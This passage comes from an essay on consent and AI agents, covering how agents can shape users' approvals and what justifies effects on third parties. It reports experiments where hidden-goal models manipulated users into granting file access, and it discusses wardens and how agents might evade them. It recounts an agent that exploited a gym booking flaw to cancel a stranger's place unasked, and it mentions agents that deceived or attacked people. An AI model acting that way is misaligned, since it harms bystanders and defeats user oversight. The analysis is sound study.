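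| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, listed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

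Showing the sponsored books first had little effect, but active persuasion had a large one. The warning and labels didn't significantly reduce the effect of persuasion. If a warning barely weakens an influence, telling Maria that her agent earns commission won't protect her much, even though on the hidden-influence account the agent may then no longer be manipulating her. But the stakes were low and the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, so people had little reason to resist.

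Neither experiment asked people to approve an agent's action. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) came closer, giving 120 people four decisions to discuss with an AI model, which in some conversations had a hidden goal. In one scenario, a coding agent helped the user set up a website while trying to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder. Across the four scenarios, people made the choice the model was seeking 65.4% of the time, though some might have made it anyway.

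The coding scenario measures manipulation of approval itself, but the model was instructed to pursue a hidden goal, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would learn to manipulate people from rewards for completed tasks. In another study of approval, Yan kept the descriptions of actions the same for everyone. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) included unnecessary data in 5 of its 20 permission questions to see how manipulation or mistakes might affect people's answers. This changes what the agent asks for but not how it asks. A more direct test would reward a model for approvals, let it write its own prompts, then give users the full facts and count how many would withdraw their approval.

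### Kumar's problem

An agent can determine a person's answer even if it isn't rewarded for approvals. In *Consent across power differentials*, the AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar asks how anyone can respect the wishes of someone over whom they have a lot of control. The more powerful party can influence whatever it uses as a sign of the other's wishes, perhaps without meaning to.

Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and say in different surroundings. She wants him to choose his own bedtime, but she knows that if she asks whether he wants to go to bed, he will say no during a game and yes after a bath, when he is in his pyjamas. She has to ask at some point, so she can't avoid influencing his answer, even if she is very fond of him and has no preference about when he goes to bed.

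The same is true of an agent that can predict Maria's answers. Suppose there are 20 accurate ways to ask about the new supplier, and the agent knows she would say yes to 12 of them and no to 8. The agent then chooses her answer by choosing how to ask. It could pick a wording at random, but then her answer would depend on chance.

If she would refuse all 20, though, the answer is her own, however the agent asks. Kumar's problem is therefore most serious for decisions about which a person has no settled view. Many ordinary decisions are like this, and a more capable agent could probably find a prompt that changes her mind about some of the others. The agent's influence also weakens Demski's argument for consent as a check on an agent that has misunderstood its user's values, because the misunderstanding may shape the answer that was supposed to reveal it.

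Kumar compares the problem with how people treat children, animals and future generations. A child can at least protest, and may later tell his parents what happened. A dog shows what it wants but can't discuss the alternatives. Future people can't answer at all, and decisions made now will help determine what they want. To treat these groups well, people usually rely on more than consent, including duties and outsiders such as teachers, who can notice when a child is unhappy.

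Maria can understand a contract, which makes her more like a surgical patient than like the child. The patient can also get a second opinion, and her surgeon can't easily predict how she would answer each phrasing of the question. But as the agent gets better at predicting Maria's answers, her position becomes more like the child's, even if she remains just as competent.

### Taking the wording away from the agent

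One safeguard is to have a separate component write the consent request. It would read the contract and describe the fee, and it wouldn't be rewarded for approvals. That removes the incentive to write misleading requests, as long as the company doesn't train the component on completed switches. But the agent still decides what to propose and what information to pass on. It might search only for suppliers with long contracts, and the component would then describe each contract accurately.

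A separate model can also advise the user. Wachowiak and colleagues gave half the participants in their experiment a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and privately warned them about possible manipulation but couldn't block anything. The warden cut manipulative agents' success rate from 65.4% to 30.4% overall, and by 39 percentage points in the file-access scenario. It also cut honest agents' success rate by 8.6 points. When an honest coding agent asked for access to a folder, people with a warden often offered something narrower, such as a single file, which seems more helpful than harmful.

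In simulated conversations, where other models played the users, even the weakest wardens cut successful manipulation from 34.7% to 13.5%, though they were less capable than the model they watched. Wardens as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. This is encouraging, but the gap between these models is small compared with the gap between Maria and an agent that can predict nearly everything she will say. Such an agent might also predict the warden's warnings and plan around them.

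Fixed, neutral wording is simpler. When the chat model in the shopping experiment used neutral descriptions, sponsored books did only slightly better than chance. A company could use one template for every contract, with the price, length and exit fee always in the same place. It can't write a template for every action an agent might take, and somebody still has to decide which facts come first. Hossain and colleagues found fewer unsafe approvals when they rearranged the same facts, although chance could explain the difference.

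A template also lets the agent choose what to propose and when. If it can pick among five suppliers and 48 half-hours in a day, it can ask in 240 ways without changing the wording. Fixed wording would make even a far more capable agent less persuasive, because it rules out the long, fact-filled conversations in which AI models did so well, but the agent could still influence Maria's answer.

### Time to reconsider

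Maria could have a week to think about the contract before it starts, or a month to cancel it for free. Either period protects her from influence that wears off quickly, such as the effect of being asked when she is tired. Both work better if the agent can't contact her about the decision in the meantime. Salerno and colleagues also suggest that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action.

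They do less against influence that leaves her content with her choice. After the shopping experiment, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and let people choose again. In the groups where the model had tried to persuade them, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Salvi and colleagues see this as evidence that people mostly stood by the choices they were persuaded to make.

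Kumar agrees that people need room to change their minds and thinks it is a mistake to treat consent as a single exchange. But an agent can also influence the second answer. If the agent is far more capable than Maria, it may predict any cancellation before she makes it, so a right to cancel helps her mainly against less capable agents.

### No credit for changing the user's mind

Another approach is to change what the agent gains by influencing Maria. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to train an agent so that it has no incentive to control a "delicate" part of its surroundings, even if controlling it would normally increase the agent's reward. Maria's opinions could be the delicate part. The agent would then get credit only for effects that don't come from changing her opinions, because the calculation sets them to what they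 would have been if the agent had taken some standard action.

Let w be the wording the agent uses, w₀ a plain standard wording, x the deal it has found, and M(w) Maria's answer to that wording. The two kinds of reward are then

ordinary reward = R(x, M(w))

path-specific reward = R(x, M(w₀))

The ordinary reward depends on how Maria answers the agent's wording. The path-specific reward instead depends on how a model of Maria predicts she would answer the standard wording, w₀. If w₀ states the fee, the agent's expected reward is 0.44 approvals per user whichever prompt it sends, so it gains nothing by hiding the fee. It can still increase its reward by finding a better deal, because that changes x.

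This removes the incentive to mislead Maria but gives the agent no reason to be honest with her. If the agent used each prompt half the time before training, the reward wouldn't change that, so the company must still require the honest prompt. The agent also gets no reward for explaining the contract well, since an explanation works by changing her mind too. And somebody has to choose w₀, which brings back the problem of finding neutral wording.

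Of the replies considered here, this one seems the most likely to work when the agent is much more capable than Maria, because it doesn't require her to notice or resist anything. But it does require developers to find every way the agent's choices can affect her opinions and, through them, its reward. A very capable agent could exploit one they missed, such as the order in which it reports suppliers over several weeks. The agent may also influence her by accident, as the babysitter does.

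### Reducing the difference in power

Kumar suggests that the only true solution may be to reduce the difference in power as far as possible and make decisions jointly, although he doubts that anyone can remove the difference completely. He counts speed, knowledge, intelligence and support from others as forms of power, and designers can reduce some of these. A company could slow the agent down, stop it from recording which prompts Maria accepted, and give her an adviser from a different company.

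With limits on its speed and length, the AI in the persuasion experiments was no more persuasive than its best human opponents. But those opponents were elite debaters who had trained against it, and few people would want someone that persuasive negotiating their consent to every purchase. A future model might also be more persuasive in 50 words than current ones are. Withholding Maria's history may not help. Wachowiak and colleagues found no clear sign that models did better when they knew a person's personality and experience, though their study may have been too small to detect an effect.

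When an agent is far more capable than Maria, limiting what her yes can authorise is probably easier than making her harder to influence. If the agent can't sign a contract that lasts longer than a month, a prompt whose wording or timing sways her can commit her to one month's electricity at most. She couldn't lift that limit by clicking Allow, so she would sometimes miss a good two-year deal.

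## What justifies effects on people who were never asked?

A one-month cap on contracts protects Maria from her own agent, but agents also affect people who have no settings to change and never see a permission prompt. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) reported a small example on 10 August 2026. Andrew, who works in the AI industry, found booking gym classes a chore and left it to OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's model Claude. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

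Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked about moving up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent found that the software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the place of the person who was first on the list, then told Andrew that he had moved up to third. He asked it to put the person back, but it couldn't, and the person would have to rejoin the list. Andrew then had the agent write to the software's provider about the flaw.

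Most later accounts draw on the ABC's report, and their main evidence is what the agent told Andrew, which is weaker than the gym's own records would be. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* adds that neither Anthropic nor the software's developer had responded to requests for comment. The accounts also differ about Andrew's request. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asks the agent to move him up, while in Tom's Hardware he asks whether there is a way to do it. If he only asked whether there was a way, he hadn't yet told the agent to do anything.

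Andrew's exact words matter less than they seem to, though. Suppose the agent had asked, "Cancel the first person's place so that you move up?", and Andrew had understood the question and clicked Allow. His consent would have been valid, but the cancellation would still have wronged the person in first place, because Andrew had no right to give up that person's place.

The Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency responsible for cyber security, published a notice about the case the next day. ASD (2026) points out that Andrew hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may involve other users. That would probably have worked here, since Andrew tried to reverse the cancellation as soon as he learned of it. But a less considerate user would have clicked Allow, and the review would not have protected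 the person in first place.

The same problem affects a safeguard that a technology journalist describes in TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*. His prompts now tell agents not to bypass restrictions, alter another person's booking or take any irreversible action "without asking me first". If "without asking me first" applies to the whole list, an agent may cancel a stranger's booking as long as its user agrees.

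### Four kinds of effect

A third party is anyone affected by an agent's action who is neither the agent's user nor its provider. That includes the person in first place and everyone who wanted a class that Andrew's agent had already filled, though they don't all have the same complaint.

| Kind of effect | Example | Whose agreement would make it acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taking what belongs to someone | Cancelling a stranger's place on a waiting list | The stranger's |
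| Using someone's data | Posting a photograph of Alice with her friends | Usually each friend's |
| Deceiving or pressing someone | Publishing an attack on a programmer who rejected the agent's code | Hardly ever anyone's |
| Competition and inconvenience | Taking the last free place in a class | Nobody's |

Singh, who gives the photograph example, suggests that the agent may have a formal fiduciary duty to Alice's friends as well as to Alice. That seems too strong, because a fiduciary puts someone's interests first, and the agent can't put both Alice and a friend first when they disagree about posting the picture. The agent only needs a duty not to post it until the friend has agreed.

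An agent can also use people's data without publishing anything. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* gives the example of a pet-care assistant that schedules deliveries. Somebody could use its records to work out when the home is empty, which matters to everyone who lives there, not just the person who set up the assistant.

Engadget mentions an OpenClaw agent that wrote a hit piece about a programmer because he had rejected its code. In another case, Muse falsely told the keyboard buyer that Robb was home. Users can't permit an agent to lie to strangers or bully them, because they have no right to do so themselves. A user who tells the agent to do it anyway shares the blame.

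Competition is different, even though it can leave people just as badly off. Someone who wanted the last place in a class misses the class whether Andrew books it first in the ordinary way or takes it from her by exploiting a flaw. The size of her loss can't explain why the first is fair and the second is wrong.

Small inconveniences can add up, however. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called TomWikiAssist, which began editing and creating Wikipedia pages in March 2026. Volunteer reviewers soon noticed it and banned it after it identified itself as an AI. One such agent takes up little of the reviewers' time, but hundreds might overwhelm them. No single edit needs each reviewer's consent, but the reviewers have good reason to want a rule about agents.

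### If everyone affected had to agree

Singh writes that, ideally, anyone whom an action affects or might affect adversely must consent to it. This rule would certainly have protected the person in first place, but it would also make moving a meeting nearly impossible.

Suppose Maria's agent wants to move her team's meeting from Tuesday morning to Wednesday at four so she can see the dentist. Nine colleagues attend the meeting. Six other people who like to work in the meeting room on Wednesdays will have to sit elsewhere, fourteen will have to move appointments with her colleagues, and eleven relatives will wait longer for somebody to come home. The change inconveniences all 40 people, so the agent asks each of them to consent. Thirty-nine agree, but a colleague's teenage son refuses because dinner will be late, so the meeting stays on Tuesday.

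If each of n people agrees with probability p, and they decide independently, then

P(everyone agrees) = pⁿ

If 40 people are each 95% likely to agree, the chance that all of them agree is about 13%. At 99% each, it is 67%. For Maria to have a 90% chance of moving her meeting, each person would have to be about 99.7% likely to agree. People's answers aren't independent, since those who dislike late meetings may well live together, but any large group is still likely to include somebody who says no.

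Faster software wouldn't help much. Singh imagines agents that ask other people's agents, and 40 agents could reply within a second. That would save everyone from having to answer, but the son's agent would still refuse if it represented him faithfully. Once he realised he had a veto, he might also ask for something in return, such as a new phone.

The rule also favours whatever was in the calendar first. Suppose a rail strike prevents three of Maria's colleagues from coming on Tuesday. Keeping the meeting on Tuesday adversely affects them too, but the agent doesn't ask them because it isn't changing anything. If it needed their consent to keep the date, they could refuse Tuesday while the son refused Wednesday, and the agent would have no permissible option.

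In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this problem for voting. The more people who must agree to a decision, the less often anyone has to live with one they opposed, but the more time and bargaining it takes. A sensible group picks the rule that minimises the combined burden of unwanted decisions and bargaining, and for most everyday decisions that rule falls well short of unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock reserved unanimity for choosing the voting rules themselves.

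This is roughly how offices work. Maria's colleagues took jobs in which the organiser may move a meeting, so they have agreed to the procedure even if they dislike the result. But the son never took a job there and nobody asked him about the procedure, so the agent's treatment of him needs some justification other than consent.

### An argument for doing nothing

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) shows that replacing the demand for consent with a simple rule against harming anyone is harder than it sounds. The paper criticizes non-consequentialist ethics, which holds that the rightness of an act doesn't depend only on how good its results are. Most non-consequentialists think we have a stronger reason not to harm people than to benefit them, and that causing a harm is worse than allowing it.

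The next step in the argument concerns the long-term effects of ordinary acts. Moving a meeting changes when people get home, and a few minutes' difference can change which child a couple later conceives. That child and the child's descendants will suffer and will harm some other people, none of which would have happened if the meeting hadn't been moved. Moving it will also lead to many benefits. But in a passage quoted in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post on the argument, MacAskill and Mogensen point out that there is no more reason to expect the indirect benefits to outweigh the harms than the reverse.

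Let B be the expected benefits of these indirect effects, H the expected harms, and w the extra weight that a harm carries when one causes it. The balance of reasons is then

B − w·H, where w > 1

If an act's benefits (B) and harms (H) are both 100 units and harms count double (w = 2), the balance is −100. If the effects are ten times larger, the balance is −1,000, so an act looks worse the more it changes the future. Doing nothing also leaves people to suffer, but allowing harm counts for less than causing it. It seems to follow that people should do as little as possible.

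In the published version of *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen reject as absurd the conclusion that we should lie in bed, and their 2019 paper suggests accepting a demanding duty to benefit people in the long term. Requiring universal consent leads to the same conclusion more directly. People who don't exist yet can't agree to anything, so the requirement would forbid any act that might adversely affect them.

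D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, accepts the philosopher Charlotte Unruh's reply that when an act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Moving the meeting changes who will suffer in the distant future but doesn't raise any particular person's risk in advance, so w falls to 1 and the balance to zero. Cancelling the gym place raised one person's chance of losing it from low to certain. The reply therefore correctly allows moving the meeting and still forbids the cancellation.

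Some risks remain. For example, driving home from the meeting at half past five may be slightly more dangerous than driving home at noon. In that case the stronger reason against causing harm still applies, but the harm is foreseeable and small, and the benefits of the meeting can outweigh it in the usual way.

D'Alessandro asks whether an AI with good moral principles would be safe, as many people hope. Deontology, the family of non-consequentialist theories built on duties and prohibitions, looks especially suitable because it takes harm so seriously. He argues that no simple ban on risking harm would work. Nearly every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so an AI that avoided all such acts could do almost nothing. It could instead avoid only acts whose risk exceeds a threshold, but any threshold is arbitrary, and the rule gives the AI no way to choose the less terrible of two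 forbidden acts.

A threshold for single acts also doesn't account for how often an agent acts. If an agent may do anything with less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, and its copies take ten million actions a day at close to that risk, they will seriously harm about ten people a day.

An AI that aims to avoid harm would not necessarily stay inactive either. D'Alessandro imagines one that treats creating new people as wrong and expects humans to use it to create perhaps 10²³ of them. If it aims to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence, it may do best to kill the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now. This requires a very powerful AI with unusual principles, and D'Alessandro notes that a duty not to kill can be interpreted in other ways. But the example is a good reason to give an agent limits on what it does now, such as never cancelling a stranger's booking, rather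 than the goal of minimising total harm.

### Five other tests

If the agent can't ask everyone and can't avoid all harm, it needs a way to tell which effects on other people are acceptable. The table applies five possible tests to the gym example. The second case is what Andrew's agent did before it touched the waiting list. The third is imaginary, and in it the agent simply books the last free place.

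| Test | Cancelling a stranger's place | Booking months too early | Taking the last free place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm principle | Wrong | Unclear, because the harm is small and spread out | Acceptable |
| Rights | Wrong without the stranger's consent | Wrong without the gym's consent | Acceptable |
| Principles nobody could reasonably reject | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable |
| Contextual integrity | Covers only the use of the stranger's booking data | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
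| Notice and a chance to object | Not enough | Not enough | Unnecessary |

Mill's harm principle forbids removing someone from a waiting list, because that harms her. Taking the last available place before she can also harms her, in a sense. Mill addressed this problem in *On Liberty* (1859), where he observed that whoever wins a competitive examination gains by other people's disappointment. He thought that society should interfere only when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force. This gives the right answer in both cases, but the answer depends mostly on whether the means were fair rather than on harm.

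Adding up the gains and losses on the waiting list shows why. Suppose the list had eight people on it and the person in first place rejoined at the end. She would drop seven places, while Andrew and six strangers would each gain one, so the cancellation would do no net harm, counted in places. Anyone who objects to it must be objecting to something other than the total.

Whether someone's consent is needed depends on their rights. The gym had given the place to a particular person, so only she could give it up, though the gym could presumably reorder the list under its own rules. Nobody held the last free place, so Andrew needed nobody's consent to book it. This is the clearest of the five tests, and an agent can apply it fairly easily by treating any record in someone else's name as belonging to that person. It can't work out people's rights from what the software lets it do. The agent told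 Andrew that the system had "zero authorization checks" on other people's cancellations, but the lack of checks didn't give it permission to cancel them.

Consent presupposes rights, so this test is only as reliable as the rights it depends on. The gym's rules determine who holds a place, but few rules yet limit how many emails an agent may send a receptionist in a morning. Rights are also of little help in judging the office meeting, because the colleague's son has no right to dinner at six.

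The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a way to think about such cases in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To test a principle meant for everybody, one compares the strongest complaint any individual would have against it with the complaints others would have against the alternatives.

Anyone with a reservation could reasonably reject a principle that lets an agent cancel other people's reservations whenever the software allows it. Their place would be secure only until somebody's agent wanted it, while Andrew would lose very little under a principle that protected reservations. It is much harder to reasonably reject the principle that the organiser may move a meeting at a day's notice unless somebody has a serious conflict. The son has a complaint about his dinner, but if every relative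 had a veto, Maria might wait months for a dentist, and her complaint would be stronger than his.

Scanlon's test gives everyone a say but not a veto, because a refusal counts only if it rests on a good enough reason. That makes it the most useful of the five for ordinary inconvenience, but it isn't a kind of consent. The son refused, and Ronald Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts applies to any claim that he would have agreed if he had been more reasonable. Maria should say that the change was fair to him and explain why.

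It also depends on who decides what is reasonable. Andrew's agent works for Andrew, and it may learn to give his complaints more weight than other people's. Someone with no stake in the booking could write the principles in advance, and the agent could apply them without judging what is reasonable each time. The gym's limit on early booking is already a principle of this kind. Each member gives up a little convenience on the understanding that the others will too, so an agent that gets around the limit takes advantage of everyone who keeps to it.

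Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, holds that passing on information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which people first shared it. Because the theory covers only information, it implies little about the cancellation, except that a gym member's agent shouldn't be handling a stranger's booking. It explains the photograph much better. Alice's friends let her take a picture at dinner on the understanding that it was for people at the table, and posting it changes who can see it. Under the same norms, her agent might be free to send the picture to a friend who was there without asking everyone again.

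Agents may strain the theory, because they carry information between settings that people normally keep apart. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* reports that experts at a workshop in Valencia in March 2026 disagreed about how to respond. Some wanted to discard the theory because agents work in spaces that don't yet have settled norms, while others thought its basic idea was sound and wanted to adapt how people apply it. Keeping the theory seems better for now, because most of what Maria's agent reads comes from familiar settings, such as a doctor's office or a family chat, where people have fairly clear expectations.

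The last option is to tell people what the agent is about to do and give them a chance to object. European data protection law works partly like this. When an organisation uses someone's personal data on the basis of its legitimate interests rather than consent, the person can object, and the organisation must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. For the meeting, Maria's agent could tell the 40 people on Monday, wait a few hours, and reconsider if somebody has a hospital appointment. Objections would give the agent information it lacked, without letting one person decide for everybody.

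Notice is a poor way to take things from people. If the agent had written to the person who held first place, "I'll cancel your booking at noon unless you object", she would have had to reply to keep what was already hers. Her silence might have meant only that she was at work. Notice is therefore best suited to cases where the agent could fairly have acted without it.

### When a service refuses the user's agent

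Sometimes the third party is a company that refuses to deal with agents. If Maria tells her agent to buy a book from a shop where she has an account, she has given all the permission she can give. The shop may still allow only people to use its website.

The leading American dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon's conditions of use restrict automated access, and in 2025 it sued Perplexity in a federal court in California. The relevant law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law used against hackers. Pattison and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the court's preliminary injunction points towards a standard under which an agent needs authorisation from both the user and the platform. The injunction isn't a final judgment, though, and Reuters reported in March 2026 that a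 court had temporarily allowed Perplexity's agents on Amazon.

Under that standard, Maria's consent is necessary but not sufficient. This fits the idea that consent removes only the complaint of the person who gives it, provided that Amazon has a legitimate complaint too. Pattison and colleagues doubt that it usually does. They argue that someone who may use a service should ordinarily be free to use it through an agent, because the agent only exercises a right she already has. In their view, an agent is much like a browser, and a website shouldn't turn a customer away because of the browser she chose.

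They also compare the agent to a relative who makes decisions for a patient. This comparison is weaker, because the relative acts for someone who can't act for herself, and Maria can click "Buy" herself. It is much stronger for a user who can't operate a mouse or read a screen, and a shop that blocks her agent may be shutting her out altogether.

People also can't delegate everything they are entitled to do. A student has a right to sit an exam but not to send a tutor in her place, and a gym may refuse to let a member send a substitute. Pattison and colleagues respond that services restrict human stand-ins because a stand-in gets something he would otherwise have paid for, while an AI agent gains nothing for itself. But the company behind the agent may gain a good deal, including subscription fees, and an exam board would object to a substitute even if the substitute gained nothing. So somebody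 still has to ask what each service is granting and to whom.

Services have several replies, which Pattison and colleagues set out and try to answer.

| What services say | How Pattison and colleagues respond |
| --- | --- |
| They own their infrastructure, and American law generally imposes no duty to help competitors | The law should change, and it already protects screen readers and ad blockers |
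| An agent may cause 20 times as much traffic as a person | Services may restrict access because of real costs |
| Agents don't look at advertisements | Users may already block advertisements |
| Companies that collect training data will pose as users' agents | Agents should identify themselves, so that services can block the rest |

The platforms themselves say that an agent generates 20 times as much traffic as a human visitor. If they are right, and a tenth of a site's visitors switch to agents, total traffic rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 times its old level. That is a serious burden, but the site could limit how many pages an agent loads or charge for the excess. Courts have treated load as important before. In 2000, an American court stopped an auction company whose software generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic.

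The argument from advertising seems incomplete because it matters how many people use agents. A site can survive a few visitors who block its advertisements, but if most people sent agents, it might have to charge everyone or close. Pattison and colleagues accept that the web will need other ways to pay for content, and suggest that agents could make tiny payments for what they read. Until such payments are common, a small publisher has a better reason to refuse agents than Amazon, which mainly wants Maria's order.

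They require a restriction to be proportionate, which means that it helps with a concrete risk, that no milder restriction would work as well, and that its costs don't outweigh its benefits. Preventing fraud, limiting server load, protecting other customers' privacy and preserving forums meant for humans can all justify a restriction. Keeping customers locked in can't, and neither can vague worries about what agents might do.

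After the waiting-list incident, Andrew's gym would have had a specific reason to worry about agents. Banning them all would still be disproportionate, because the real fault was that anyone could cancel anyone else's reservation, and a person with some technical skill could have done so without an agent. The gym's supplier could fix that by checking who is cancelling. ASD similarly advises organisations to scan their software for weaknesses and authenticate the people who use it. If agents then started taking every place in the first second after booking opened, the gym could draw lots among everyone who applied in the first hour, which would give members who book by hand a fair chance and let the others keep their agents.

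A bank has a stronger case for refusing, at least if it must refund fraudulent payments. When Maria gives an agent her banking password, the bank can't easily tell the agent from a thief, and it may have to pay for the mistake. But it could offer agents their own credentials with a low spending limit, which would protect it better than a ban that people secretly ignored.

Much of the current problem comes from secrecy. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which services quietly block or slow down agents, and developers disguise agents as human visitors. They want services to disclose how they treat agents, and agents to identify themselves and the people they act for. On services that people can visit anonymously, an agent could show that somebody has authorised it without revealing who.

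Suppose the shop refuses Maria's agent for a bad reason, such as wanting her to use the shop's own assistant. The agent could probably get in by imitating her mouse movements. But that would deceive the shop, and Maria can't permit that on the shop's behalf, even if she is right that it should let her agent in. The agent should tell her that the shop has refused, and she can complain, buy the book herself, or find another shop that accepts her agent's order.
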